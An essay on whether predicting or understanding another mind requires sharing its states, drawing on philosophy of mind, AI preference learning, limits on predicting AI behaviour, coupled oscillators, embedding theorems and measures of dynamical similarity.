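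The intentional stance counts as a behavioural model, since it needs no access to internal states, but it relies on more than a record of behaviour. You can use it on a stranger because much of the prediction comes from assuming that she is rational. Heal would add that you judge what Ben ought to conclude by thinking about burst pipes yourself. Dennett started by assuming perfect rationality, revised that assumption downwards where necessary, and set aside the hard problems that irrational people raise. The mug owners raise one such problem, since they misjudged their own asking price.

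### Patterns and the disagreement about Ella

A decade later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that beliefs are real patterns in what people do. He counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture might have ten rows of ninety dots, printed ten black, ten white and so on, with a few dots wrong. The pattern is real because giving the rule and listing the exceptions is shorter than listing all 900 dots.

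His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess. You could then predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or you could work out the best move for White and predict that the program will play it. The second method's predictions will sometimes be wrong if the program plays badly, but it takes far less work.

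Two people can find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who each interpret a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Both do well over the years. When they disagree, each sometimes wins, with no pattern in the wins that would let either improve his theory. In one momentous disagreement, Brown expects Ella to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argued that even if Brown is right, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he had always allowed for, as Brown did when he was wrong about her ordering lobster. Dennett concluded that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described Ella's real beliefs.

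This claim is about beliefs, and Dennett conceded much more about prediction. He accepted that someone with enough detail about what was going on inside Ella might have predicted her decision, but said that using it would mean leaving the intentional stance. A friend deciding whether to stay with Ella that night would want this detail, whatever philosophers decide about her beliefs.

### Yudkowsky's direct model

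Dennett did not specify what goes on in the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took up that question in his 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds*. He largely agreed with the simulation theorists about humans. He argued that someone who tried to build a theory of brains from scratch, as physicists study gravity, would not find a good hypothesis in a lifetime, so people have to use their own brains as the model. He called this empathy and reserved "sympathy" for wincing when someone else winces, which is closer to resonance.

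He then argued that an AI would not have to work this way. Unlike a human brain, which can't set aside part of itself to be someone else, a computer can easily give its resources to a new task. The AI could therefore create a separate "mind-instance", perhaps running different algorithms from its own, without changing its own state. Yudkowsky wrote that it "can just model the other mind directly". His example is a machine whose only goal is paperclips and which has to deal with people to get them. It would predict what pleases them without being pleased when they smile.

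Yudkowsky's "direct model" could be a model of the mind's mechanism or only of its behaviour. The separate mind-instance sounds like a model of the mechanism, with internal states that change by the same rules as the human's. But he also described the paperclip machine as modelling people's "probable reactions to various stimuli", as if they were machines with buttons, and that could be a purely behavioural model. An AI could build a behavioural model from a long record of what people do, but it could be sure it had modelled the mechanism only if it knew something about how brains work.

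A defender of resonance might say that the mind-instance is a form of resonance after all, because the AI now contains a state that unfolds as yours does. Yudkowsky could answer that the state belongs to the simulation and not to the AI, just as a computer can simulate a storm without getting wet. I think this answer is fair about prediction but less convincing about experience, since a detailed enough simulation of a grieving person might itself grieve, and the AI running it might still have no idea what grief is like.

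The argument shows that an AI could in principle predict people without sharing their states, but not how it would find the right model. Yudkowsky called such a model "A hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger", and a machine with enough computing power might well search through far more hypotheses than a person can. But more computing power doesn't help the AI choose between hypotheses that all fit everything it has observed.

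### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, also from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaving intelligently isn't enough for being intelligent. In the Turing test, a judge types questions to a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced against machines, so Block targeted an improved version that doesn't depend on them, in which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

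Block then imagined a machine that meets this definition for an hour. Its programmers store every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge might say. But it only looks up strings, so Block concluded that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

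Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge typed only a hundred words, each from a vocabulary of a thousand, there would be 10^300 possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block could accept this, because a definition of intelligence fails if it gives the wrong answer in any possible case. But a real system that talks sensibly for an hour is not using such a table, so good conversation is still evidence of some organised processing, as Dennett thought.

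The example also doesn't support the view that you must resemble a mind to understand it. Block discussed Martians who write for human journals and enjoy human films, although psychologists find that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thought calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism. In his view, some mechanisms rule out intelligence, but many different ones allow it.

During the hour, you can also predict Block's machine as well as you can predict an ordinary person, by treating it as one. If you ask it the way to the station, you can expect directions, and if you insult it, an offended reply. The table could even serve as a behavioural model. From a table of everything Anna would say in reply to anything, you could predict whether she would come if you moved the dinner to your flat, but you would have to work out for yourself that the restaurant was the reason.

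After the hour, a person will go on talking, while the machine will have run out of stored lines. Someone who had seen the table would know this in advance, but no conversation within the hour could have revealed it.

### Moore's theorem

The mathematician Edward Moore had proved something more general in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He considered machines with a finite number of internal states that change state with each input and produce outputs. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but can't open the machine. Moore showed that, for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment.

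Suppose a box has one button and a lamp, and the lamp lights each of the thousand times you press the button. The box may be built to light the lamp at every press, or it may count the presses and leave the lamp dark on the thousand-and-first. If you press once more and the lamp lights, the box may still be built to leave it dark on the thousand-and-second.

If you know that the box has at most ten internal states, however, and the lamp lights on each of the first ten presses, you can conclude that it always will. By the eleventh press the box must be back in a state it has already been in, so it will repeat what it did before. Moore proved a similar result for machines with several buttons, provided that you know a limit on the number of states and that the machine can get from any state to any other. Without the second condition, one press might change the machine for good, and you would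 never learn what it would have done otherwise. Bereavement is rather like this, because nobody can return Anna to February and try something else.

A brain is finite, so in principle its number of states is limited. But that limit is too large to help an observer. Even if each of its 86 billion or so neurons could only be on or off, there would be 2^86,000,000,000 possible combinations. And if you identified a machine completely by Moore's method, you would still know only how it responds to every sequence of inputs. You could never tell two machines with different insides but the same responses apart from their behaviour, and the same would be true of a person and a conversation table that never ran out.

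In practice you would bet that the box always lights the lamp, because that is the simpler hypothesis. Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the same data, and Moore's theorem doesn't show that they are wrong to. But simplicity is a poor guide for inferring preferences.

### Armstrong and Mindermann on preferences

Researchers who want AI systems to serve human values have tried to get the systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this can work when people don't always choose what is best for them. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, turns these values into a policy, π, which specifies what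 the person does in every situation. Any pair of planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π fits the person's behaviour.

Suppose Anna can go to the dinner or stay at home, and she always stays at home. At least three pairs fit.

| Reading of Anna | Value of home | Value of dinner | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value | Stays at home |
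| Perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value | Stays at home |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Stays at home whatever the values | Stays at home |

The first Anna wants to be at home and gets what she wants. The second would rather be at the dinner but always chooses the option she values less. The same holds for every choice she ever makes if we reverse all her values and have her pick the lowest instead of the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the rewards and produce the observed policy.

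This is stronger than Moore's result in one way, because the observer in their proof already knows the whole policy and can predict every choice perfectly, but still can't find out what the person wants. This matters a lot if you are going to act on Anna's behalf, because leaving her alone might give her exactly what she wants or exactly what she doesn't. If you toss a coin, she will lose on average no more than half of what she could lose from the worst choice, and no policy can guarantee anything better.

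The readings also make different predictions if something changes how Anna chooses without changing what she wants, even though they agree about everything she does as she is now. Suppose therapy leads the perfectly irrational Anna to act in her own interest. She will then come to the dinner, while the rational Anna will still stay at home.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perfectly irrational reading, although most people find that reading absurd and expect simplicity to exclude it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Once you have a program for Anna's policy, each reading in the table takes only a few more lines, so all three are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account of her, with realistic wants and ordinary human failings, needs much more detail and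 will probably be longer. Reversing both the wants and the way of choosing in any such account gives another of about the same length. Part of this argument is informal, because a program's length depends on the computer language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

The result is awkward for Dennett, who thought that a pattern was real if it shortened the description, because compression doesn't favour the account that people would accept. He could reply that the rational and irrational readings are two notations for one pattern, as Fahrenheit and Celsius are for temperature, but then he would have to explain why they disagree about the effects of therapy. He would do better to rely on the other half of his method, attributing the desires that a creature ought to have, which rules out the second reading. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, such an assumption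 can't come from observing the person. Since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, they must already share assumptions of this kind.

### A medical AI with two possible world models

Prediction itself becomes uncertain when the situation changes, and three researchers at Google DeepMind worked out by how much. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, considered an observer who is trying to predict an AI. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

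- The AI behaves as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a model of what affects what.
- The model is correct about the effects of each of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.
- The AI always chooses what it expects to be best, and the observer knows what counts as best.
- The observer has seen the results of every available decision often enough to know their probabilities.

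They give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two patients in five already have blood pressure at a certain level, and A works for both of these patients while B works for one. Of the other three patients, A works for one, B works for a different one, and neither works for the third. The AI therefore prefers A, which works for three patients in five, while B works for two.

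Now suppose that every patient starts taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at that level. Nothing changes for the first two patients. But nobody has seen how the other three respond to A or B at that level, so the AI could believe almost anything about them and still be right about everything observed so far. If it believes A will now succeed with four patients in five and B with one, it chooses A. If it believes A will succeed with two and B with four, it chooses B. AIs with these different beliefs have behaved identically until now, so the observer can't tell which one he is dealing with.

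You can work out the limits from the same numbers. The least by which the AI could favour A is the success of A among the patients already at that level, minus the success of B among them, minus the share of patients who were not at that level:

0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The last term covers the worst case, in which the AI believes that B would work for all the unseen patients and A for none. In the opposite case, it could favour A by as much as 0.8. Zero lies between these limits, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If more than two-thirds of the patients had already been at that level, with the same success rates among them, the lower limit would have been above zero, and he could have predicted that the AI would choose A.

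So the observer's success depends on how much of the new situation already occurred in the old one. Bellot and colleagues prove that the limits tighten if the observer has also watched the AI in settings where somebody had fixed some of the relevant conditions. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out. Knowing what the new patients are like helps, but perhaps not enough. In an older population where nine in ten have the relevant blood pressure, the guaranteed limits are still consistent with the AI choosing either treatment.

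They also prove that behaviour can't show whether an AI means to be fair, in the sense of believing that a patient would have done equally well if he had belonged to another group, because a belief in perfect fairness is compatible with any behaviour. Fairness in this sense concerns the reasons for a decision, which better predictions would not have revealed.

The assumptions can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the AI pursues something that is only correlated with health, the limits become wider, and if the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, he can't predict anything in the new setting. On the other hand, the limits cover every model that fits, however peculiar, and an observer who thought some models much more likely than others could often make a good guess. Experiments are needed to find out how often trained systems actually go wrong. Anna's case is harder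 in one respect, because bereavement may change how she chooses as well as her circumstances, whereas in the medical example only the patients change.

### Does robustness require a causal model?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate causal model of them. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect.

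The proof infers the agent's model from its choices. Suppose you know that option A is worse than option B by 0.2 in dry weather, but not how much better it is in wet weather. You vary the chance of rain and find that the agent switches to A when the chance passes one in four. At that point the two options are equally good, so A's advantage in wet weather, multiplied by 0.25, must equal 0.2 multiplied by 0.75, which makes the advantage 0.6. An agent that switches at the right point must contain this number in some form. With enough choices under enough different conditions, you can recover the whole causal model.

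We can apply this to other minds by treating the predictor as the agent and Anna as part of its surroundings. To stay accurate through every change in Anna's life, and in how she responds to it, the predictor would have to know what causes what in her behaviour. A list of past invitations would not be enough. *Grokking the intentional stance* similarly argues, about Dennett's strategy, that a model of an agent's beliefs and desires will carry over to new situations best if it mirrors the causes of the agent's behaviour.

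The theorem applies only partly to predicting people. Nobody predicts other people well under every possible change, so nobody meets its main condition. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that the outcome depends on, but your prediction about Anna may change how you speak to her and so what she does. And you can have causal knowledge about Anna, such as that crowds exhaust her and quiet company doesn't, without knowing anything about her brain or feeling exhausted yourself. The theorem therefore counts against thin behavioural models but doesn't support the claim that a predictor must share the other mind's state.

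### What contact adds, and what looking inside adds

Resonance seems to offer a way round these results because it draws on more than a record of past behaviour. When you sit with Anna, you hear her words and tone and see her face and posture, but all of this is behaviour that a behavioural model could use too. Resonance adds only your own mind, which turns those signals into a state and carries the state forward. In effect, you assume that whatever you can't observe in Anna works as it does in you.

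That can be a very good assumption. Gemini modelling, where you use your own instance of someone's belief to see where it leads, also depends on it. The assumption lets you settle on one reading of the table of Anna's preferences, because you know you don't usually choose what you like least. Between two people with similar brains and lives, it may rule out most of the strange possibilities that the proofs allow.

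But the assumption is not evidence about Anna, and contact with her can't fully check it. Two medical AIs could each have one of the two world models in Bellot and colleagues' example, each predicting the other by working out what it would do itself. They would agree about every patient they met, and each would have every reason to think that the other works as it does. When the second drug arrived, each would mispredict the other. Two people could be in the same position after years of friendship if their feelings have moved together in ordinary times but neither has yet lost anyone. The proofs show that resonance and behavioural models both depend on assumptions about what nobody has observed. In unfamiliar cases, resonance therefore has the advantage only where the other mind really is like yours.

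Knowledge of the mechanism, by contrast, adds evidence. Anyone who opens Moore's box can count its states. An engineer who could read the medical AI's world model could find out what the AI predicts for the three unseen patients. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge helps. The observer gets strictly tighter limits if he knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once he accounts for one further variable.

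Preferences are harder to settle this way. Suppose a neuroscientist found a quantity in Anna's brain that was lowest for the option she always chose. Anna might be choosing what she values least, or the quantity might measure how much she dislikes each option, in which case she is choosing sensibly. To tell which, the neuroscientist would have to look at what else the quantity does, such as whether Anna is relieved or miserable when it falls, and would still need some idea of how wanting normally works. A complete account of the mechanism may also take far too long to use, which was the problem Dennett's Martian had.

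You can also get new evidence without looking inside a system. A long record of its behaviour can sometimes reveal its hidden states, under conditions that mathematicians have worked out. Varied behaviour is more informative than repeated behaviour, as the results on several settings show. If Anna lost her mother ten years ago and you remember that she avoided crowds but wanted visitors that spring, that memory is probably a better guide to June than the last four birthday dinners.

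## Mathematical models of shared dynamical states

In 1665 Christiaan Huygens wrote to his father about two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. *Huygens' clocks revisited* recounts that after about half an hour the pendulums were swinging with the same period, in opposite directions. Huygens first suspected air currents, but more experiments convinced him that each clock was nudging the other through the beam. Scientists call it coupling when one system affects how another changes. Resonance also needs coupling, because it depends on contact, and clocks offer a simple way to study how much coupling keeps two systems synchronized.

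### Two coupled oscillators

Picture each clock as a point moving round a circle, with one full turn for each complete swing. The point's angle, θ, is its phase. Left alone, the two points turn at speeds ω₁ and ω₂. Now let each pull the other towards itself with strength *K*:

rate of change of θ₁ = ω₁ + *K* sin(θ₂ − θ₁)

rate of change of θ₂ = ω₂ + *K* sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

Suppose θ₁ belongs to the faster clock, and write φ = θ₁ − θ₂ for its lead. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

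rate of change of φ = (ω₁ − ω₂) − 2*K* sin φ

The clocks lock when the lead φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = (ω₁ − ω₂)/(2*K*). The 2 appears because the coupling both slows the clock that is ahead and speeds up the one behind. A sine can't exceed 1, so the clocks can lock only if their speeds differ by at most 2*K*. *Quantum synchronization* (2026) derives the same limit for two weakly coupled oscillators.

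If the two natural speeds differ by 1 radian per second and *K* is 0.4, the coupling can cut the leader's gain by at most 0.8 radians per second, so the leader keeps pulling ahead and laps the follower about every 10.5 seconds. If *K* is 0.6, the coupling can cancel up to 1.2 radians per second, and the lead settles at about 56 degrees, where sin φ = 1/1.2. If something pushes the lead up to 60 degrees, the coupling outweighs the difference in speed and brings it back. The equation also balances at about 124 degrees, but even the smallest disturbance there grows. *Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (2025) proves that only the smaller angle is stable.

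The equation is consistent with both Bach's claim about similar architecture and his concession that people who are wired differently can resonate with more work. Oscillators with nearly equal speeds lock under very weak coupling, and those with less similar speeds need stronger coupling. But similarity here means only similar speed. With *K* at 0.6, the clocks stay locked until their speeds differ by 1.2, and beyond that neither can keep a steady lead over the other. Noise can break the lock at smaller differences. *Hydrodynamic synchronization of flagellar oscillators* (2015) describes "phase slips", in which one oscillator completes an extra cycle before the two fall back into step.

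Two pendulum clocks can synchronize without understanding each other, so synchrony alone is not understanding. The same is true of synchrony between people's brains. Synchrony can even hide how each individual behaves alone. Two locked oscillators of this kind turn at the average of their natural speeds, so watching only the locked pair doesn't reveal either one's natural speed. If Anna cheers up because you are there, the mood you share is poor evidence of how she is when you leave. For *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks*, Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues (2016) built two monumental clocks and joined them through a wooden structure. The pendulums swung together in the same direction, and both clocks ran slow.

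### When one state depends on another

Your sadness on Anna's behalf may be milder than hers and lag behind it, yet still follow it closely. The mathematical definition of generalised synchronisation covers such cases. Two systems show it when the state of the responding system, *y*, is a function of the state of the driving system, *x*, written *y* = ψ(*x*). *Synchronization of Chaos* (2017) explains that this can happen even when the two systems work quite differently. If *y* = *x*, the synchronisation is called identical.

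Most of this research concerns chaotic systems, in which two almost equal starting states soon lead to very different behaviour. To test whether a drive determines the state of a responding system, you build a second copy of that system, start it in a different state, and expose both copies to the same drive. If the copies converge, their states depend only on the drive and no longer on where they started. *Generalized Synchronization of Coupled Chaotic Systems* (2014) applies the test to Rössler systems, which are sets of three equations that produce chaos. The copies converge at a coupling strength of 0.20 but stay unrelated at 0.15.

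Nobody can copy a person, but two friends can roughly stand in for two copies. If one arrives at Anna's flat elated and the other irritable, and both leave subdued, their moods now seem to depend more on hers than on the afternoons they had before. But the friends are different people, so they might have become subdued for different reasons.

The definition also runs in only one direction. If Anna's anger and her exhaustion both leave you feeling flat, your state depends entirely on hers, but you can't work back from it to which one she feels. To do that, you need ψ to be invertible, so that each state of yours corresponds to exactly one of hers. *Invertible generalized synchronization* (2018) proposes that brains and artificial networks might learn through this stronger relation. In one demonstration, the researchers fed a network of 2,000 nodes the sum of the signals from two chaotic systems.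 They trained it on examples in which they knew the separate signals, and could then read an approximation of each one from the network's activity. With suitable training, then, a network's state can track each source even when the network receives only a mixture.

### Two simulated songbirds

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) proposed generalised synchronisation as a mathematical model of communication. If I have to model your mind, and your mind contains a model of mine, then my model must contain a model of your model of me, and so on without end. They avoided this regress by having us both model what we are doing together, such as singing a song, and treat it as the same song whoever is singing.

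Their simulation of two birds works like this:

1. Each bird has an internal model of song made from two Lorenz systems, another standard set of chaotic equations. The fast one controls the pitch and loudness of single chirps. The slow one changes over seconds and switches the fast one on and off, which groups the chirps into songs.
2. A listening bird uses the model to predict the next sound. It compares the prediction with what it hears and uses the error to correct its estimate of where the song has got to.
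3. A singing bird uses the same model to predict what its vocal muscles will feel, and its reflexes move the muscles until the prediction comes true. It has to turn down the weight it gives to hearing while it sings, because its own voice reaches it slightly late. When Friston and Frith left the weight high, the song lost its structure.
4. One bird sings for two seconds while the other listens, and then they swap. Both start in random states.

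The birds' internal states wandered independently when they were out of earshot, but synchronised almost immediately when they could hear each other. By the end of its first turn at listening, the second bird's estimates matched the first bird's, so it could take up the song where the other had stopped. Each turn continued the song without repeating what came before, so the birds weren't copying each other.

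Friston and Frith mention Huygens's clocks as an early case of this kind of synchrony, but the birds also predict the song, and in that limited sense they understand it. In another run, Friston and Frith played a bird a song without its last chirps. The bird's prediction error jumped when the song broke off, and for a moment it registered a chirp that never came, at the right time but at too low a pitch. A clock does nothing comparable when its neighbour stops.

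How much the birds understand about each other depends on the model Friston and Frith gave them at the start. Friston and Frith say the simulations worked only because both birds had the same model. In the notation used for Anna, each bird begins with the right rules, *f*, and only has to find the present condition, *x*. Finding *x* is a real achievement, because the song is chaotic and a small error would soon spoil the prediction. But an alien mind, and perhaps a bereaved friend's too, is hard to understand because you don't have *f*. The programmers also fixed the turns and told each bird when to listen.

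In a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, Friston and Frith report that the birds acquire the same model by singing to each other, which gradually changes both models until they match. This removes part of the assumption, but the two learners are still what they describe as "formally similar". A bird that can adjust its model to match a partner of its own kind may be unable to match a partner of another kind.

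They also argue that generalised synchrony is inevitable when two systems try to predict each other, because the pair will settle into a small set of joint states, and your state will then limit which states I can be in. This is a much weaker relation than the one between the birds. It can leave many possibilities open, and most of what matters about a friend might depend on which of them is true. They expect generalised rather than identical synchrony in conversations where one person knows more. Their example is Friston explaining his theory to Frith, which they say would change Frith's concept a lot and Friston's a little. They did not simulate that case, though it would have been closer to the ordinary problem of understanding someone whose model differs from yours.

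### Adopting part of a partner's intentions

Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, built agents that share states only partly. Their agents work in pairs in small simulated kitchens, based on the video game *Overcooked*, and earn points by delivering onion and tomato soups. Each agent holds probabilities over what it might do next, such as fetching a tomato or a plate. It also watches its partner and estimates what the partner intends. Then comes what the researchers call belief resonance, in which the agent shifts its own probabilities towards the ones it has inferred:

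new probability = own probability + *s* × (partner's probability − own probability)

The susceptibility parameter, *s*, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent ignores its partner's intentions, and at 1 it adopts them completely. Suppose an agent gives a 70% probability to fetching a tomato and 30% to fetching a plate, and infers that its partner is 90% likely to be going for a plate. If *s* is 0.5, the agent's own probabilities become 40% for the tomato and 60% for the plate. The agent then checks the result against what the kitchen allows. If the partner is blocking the way to the plates, it fetches the tomato instead. When the researchers put this check before the resonance step, the agents did well only with very low values of *s*.

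Belief resonance hardly helped when both agents could see the orders. In the highest-scoring kitchen, the average rose from 268.5 points without resonance to 270.5 with the best settings, a difference within the margin of error. Resonance helped much more when only one agent could see the orders. Scores fell without it, but largely recovered with the best settings in four of the five kitchens. The informed agent did best with *s* at 0 or 0.1, while the uninformed one needed a value between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on the kitchen. When both agents' values were above 0.6, scores dropped sharply because each agent kept giving up its own aim for its partner's and neither led.

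In a related task with salads, the researchers compared their agents with Bayesian Delegation, a method that plans the joint work explicitly.

| Agents | Tasks completed | Average steps | Computing time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief resonance | 76% | 71 | 1.5 seconds |
| Belief resonance, best settings | 89% | 61 | 1.3 seconds |
| Bayesian Delegation | 92% | 37 | 35 minutes |

Resonance evidently provided most of the benefit with little effort. But the researchers found the best settings by trying every pair of values in steps of 0.1 on the same tasks, so two agents who had to guess their settings would probably do worse.

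I don't think these results support the claim that understanding requires a shared state. The agent infers what its partner intends before it adopts anything, by computing what it would do itself under each possible intention. This is simulation, with the usual assumption that the partner works as the agent does. The susceptibility parameter *s* only affects what happens afterwards, so an agent with *s* at 0 can have an equally good estimate of its partner's intentions and not act on it. Pöppel and colleagues found that adopting someone's aims can help you work with them, especially when they know something you don't.

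### Rebuilding hidden states from one signal

The songbirds started with matching rules. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem about how much an observer without matching rules can recover from a long record of a single signal.

Suppose you film a pendulum and record only how far the bob is to the left or right of centre. When the reading is zero, you know the bob is at the bottom of its swing, but not which way it is moving. If you also have the reading from a moment earlier, you can work out the direction. The earlier reading substitutes for a measurement of velocity.

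Takens generalised this. Assume that the state of a hidden system moves smoothly, by a fixed rule and without noise, over a bounded surface of *m* dimensions (a compact manifold). You measure one quantity *y* that depends smoothly on the state, and you make a list of its present value and some past ones, a time τ apart:

[*y*(*t*), *y*(*t* − τ), *y*(*t* − 2τ), …]

If the list has at least 2*m* + 1 entries then, generically, each hidden state corresponds to exactly one list, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) explains that "generically" means this fails only for exceptional choices of the measured quantity, and that an arbitrarily small change to such a quantity would make it hold.

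The number 2*m* + 1 is easiest to understand with a pendulum that always swings to the same height. Its states form a loop, so *m* is 1, and the lists form a loop as well. A loop drawn on paper may cross itself, and two different states would share the same list at the crossing. In three dimensions the strands can pass over each other, and if they touch, a slight nudge separates them. Three readings are therefore enough for any loop, although two would do for this pendulum. *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems* (2026) illustrates the theorem with a Lorenz system, which has three changing quantities and settles into a set of states called an attractor. Three successive readings of one quantity, plotted against each other, also trace out an attractor.

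The lists also change as the hidden states do. Let *f* be the rule that moves the hidden state forward one step, and let Φ turn a state into its list. *An Information Criterion for Inferring Coupling in Distributed Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives the rule for the lists as

*F* = Φ ∘ *f* ∘ Φ⁻¹

Reading this from right to left, you turn the list back into a hidden state, let that state change, and write down the new list. So a model that always predicts the next list correctly follows the same rule as the hidden system, with the states renamed. Mathematicians call the renaming a smooth change of coordinates. It is like redrawing a map in another projection, where the distances change but every road still joins the same towns.

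Such a model is behavioural, yet it contains a state that evolves as the hidden one does. Because this likeness arose through the signal, it also meets the definition of resonance. Under Takens's conditions, a good enough model of behaviour could therefore contain the shared state that the other view requires, so the two views need not exclude each other.

The theorem guarantees only that the lists contain enough information, not that a particular model will use it. A model with a few good rules of thumb might predict Anna's ordinary weeks very well without containing anything like her state. The theorem also covers only the states that the system visits while it follows one fixed rule, so a perfect reconstruction of Anna from before March would not include her grief. The proofs that behaviour underdetermines a mind concern conditions nobody has observed, so the theorem doesn't overturn them.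 The reconstruction would also have no labels. If a quantity in it rose and fell with something in Anna, you would still have to find out what that something was.

### Noise, outside inputs and short records

Takens left out noise, and every real record contains some. Yap, Eftekhari and colleagues (2014), in *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding*, point out that small imperfections can then have arbitrarily large effects. The theorem guarantees that different states have different lists, but *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) notes that even states far apart can have lists that are close together. If Anna writes nearly the same messages in a week when she is recovering as in a week when she is putting on a brave face, one careless reply from her could make you mistake one week for the other. Yap and colleagues show that the reconstruction is stable under certain conditions,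 and in practice people usually take more readings than the theorem requires. They also have to choose the time between readings carefully. If you asked Anna how she was every minute, you would keep getting the same answer, and if you asked every six months, the answers might have little to do with each other.

The theorem also assumes a system with no outside influences, but Anna is affected by events, which *u* represented in *f*(*x*, *u*). *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling recordings of brain activity together with behaviour, includes measured inputs because leaving them out can make their rhythm look like the brain's own. Suppose Anna's sister rings every Sunday evening and upsets her. If you don't know about the calls, you may conclude that Anna's mood dips every Monday on its own. Your predictions will be good until the calls stop. Your model of her behaviour then fails in an unfamiliar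 case because it lacks an input, and someone who sat with Anna on Mondays and felt sad with her would make the same mistake.

High dimension is probably the worst problem for anything like a mind. To learn the rule, you need to have seen the system in or near most of its states. If two quantities describe the state and you distinguish ten levels of each, there are 100 combinations. With ten quantities there are ten billion, which would take over 300 years to see at one new combination per second. A mind may need fewer readings, because its activity might keep to a small part of what is possible, and the number needed should ideally depend only on the dimension of that part. Nobody knows how small that part is for a person over a whole life. The record of an event that happens once, such as the death of a husband, also stays short however long you watch.

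### Measuring shared dynamics

To find out whether two systems share dynamics, researchers need a measure that ignores how each system happens to arrange its states. In 2023 Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed one called Dynamical Similarity Analysis, or DSA. They aimed at a relation called conjugacy, which is the renaming from Takens's theorem in general form. Let *f* and *g* be the rules of the two systems. The systems are conjugate if some reversible, continuous relabelling φ of the states gives the same result whether you relabel first and then take a step, or take the step first:

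*g* ∘ φ = φ ∘ *f*

DSA approximates this in stages. You record activity inside each system and turn it into lists of past values, as Takens did. For each system you then fit a matrix *A*, a table of numbers that converts one list into the next as well as a linear rule can. Linear rules are crude, but with long enough lists they can describe quite complicated behaviour. Last, you rotate or reflect one system's matrix until it fits the other's as closely as possible, and the mismatch that remains is the distance between them:

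*d* = min ‖*A*₁ − *C* *A*₂ *C*⁻¹‖, over all rotations and reflections *C*

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on networks whose dynamics were already known. They trained 240 small networks to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. All of them solve the task with eight stable states, one for each combination, but networks of different designs arrange these states differently. A standard comparison of shapes sorted the networks by design, while DSA correctly put nearly all the distances between them close to zero. The researchers also adjusted the inputs to three systems that reach decisions in different ways, so that their average activity looked identical. The shape comparison couldn't tell these systems apart, but DSA separated them almost perfectly. The results were encouraging, but the true dynamics behind brain recordings aren't known in advance.

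In July 2026, Godara, Tay and Mattar showed in *Beyond DSA* that DSA can either overstate or understate the difference between two systems' dynamics. Relabelling a system's states may stretch some regions of the state space and squeeze others, which no rotation can do. They took a simple system in which a point moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the middle at each step, and measured the point's position on an unevenly stretched scale. The dynamics were the same, so the distance should have stayed near zero, but DSA's distance, rescaled for comparison, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8.

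Their example of the opposite error uses endless sequences of symbols that move along one place at each step, with two symbols in one system and three in the other. DSA tries to approximate each system's exact linear description, and these descriptions match perfectly. But no relabelling can turn one system into the other, because 2ⁿ sequences return to their starting point after *n* steps in the first system and 3ⁿ do in the second. Godara and colleagues conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance establishes whether two systems work alike.

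Godara and colleagues proposed a replacement, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis, which considers only matches that an actual relabelling of states could produce. On the stretched ruler, the distance it measured never exceeded about 0.08. However, they gave the method a family of possible relabellings that included the right one. For two people's brains, or a brain and a language model, nobody knows what that family should contain. They present the method as a template rather than a finished tool. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) instead compares the rules of two models directly, without running them, so it requires a model of each system.

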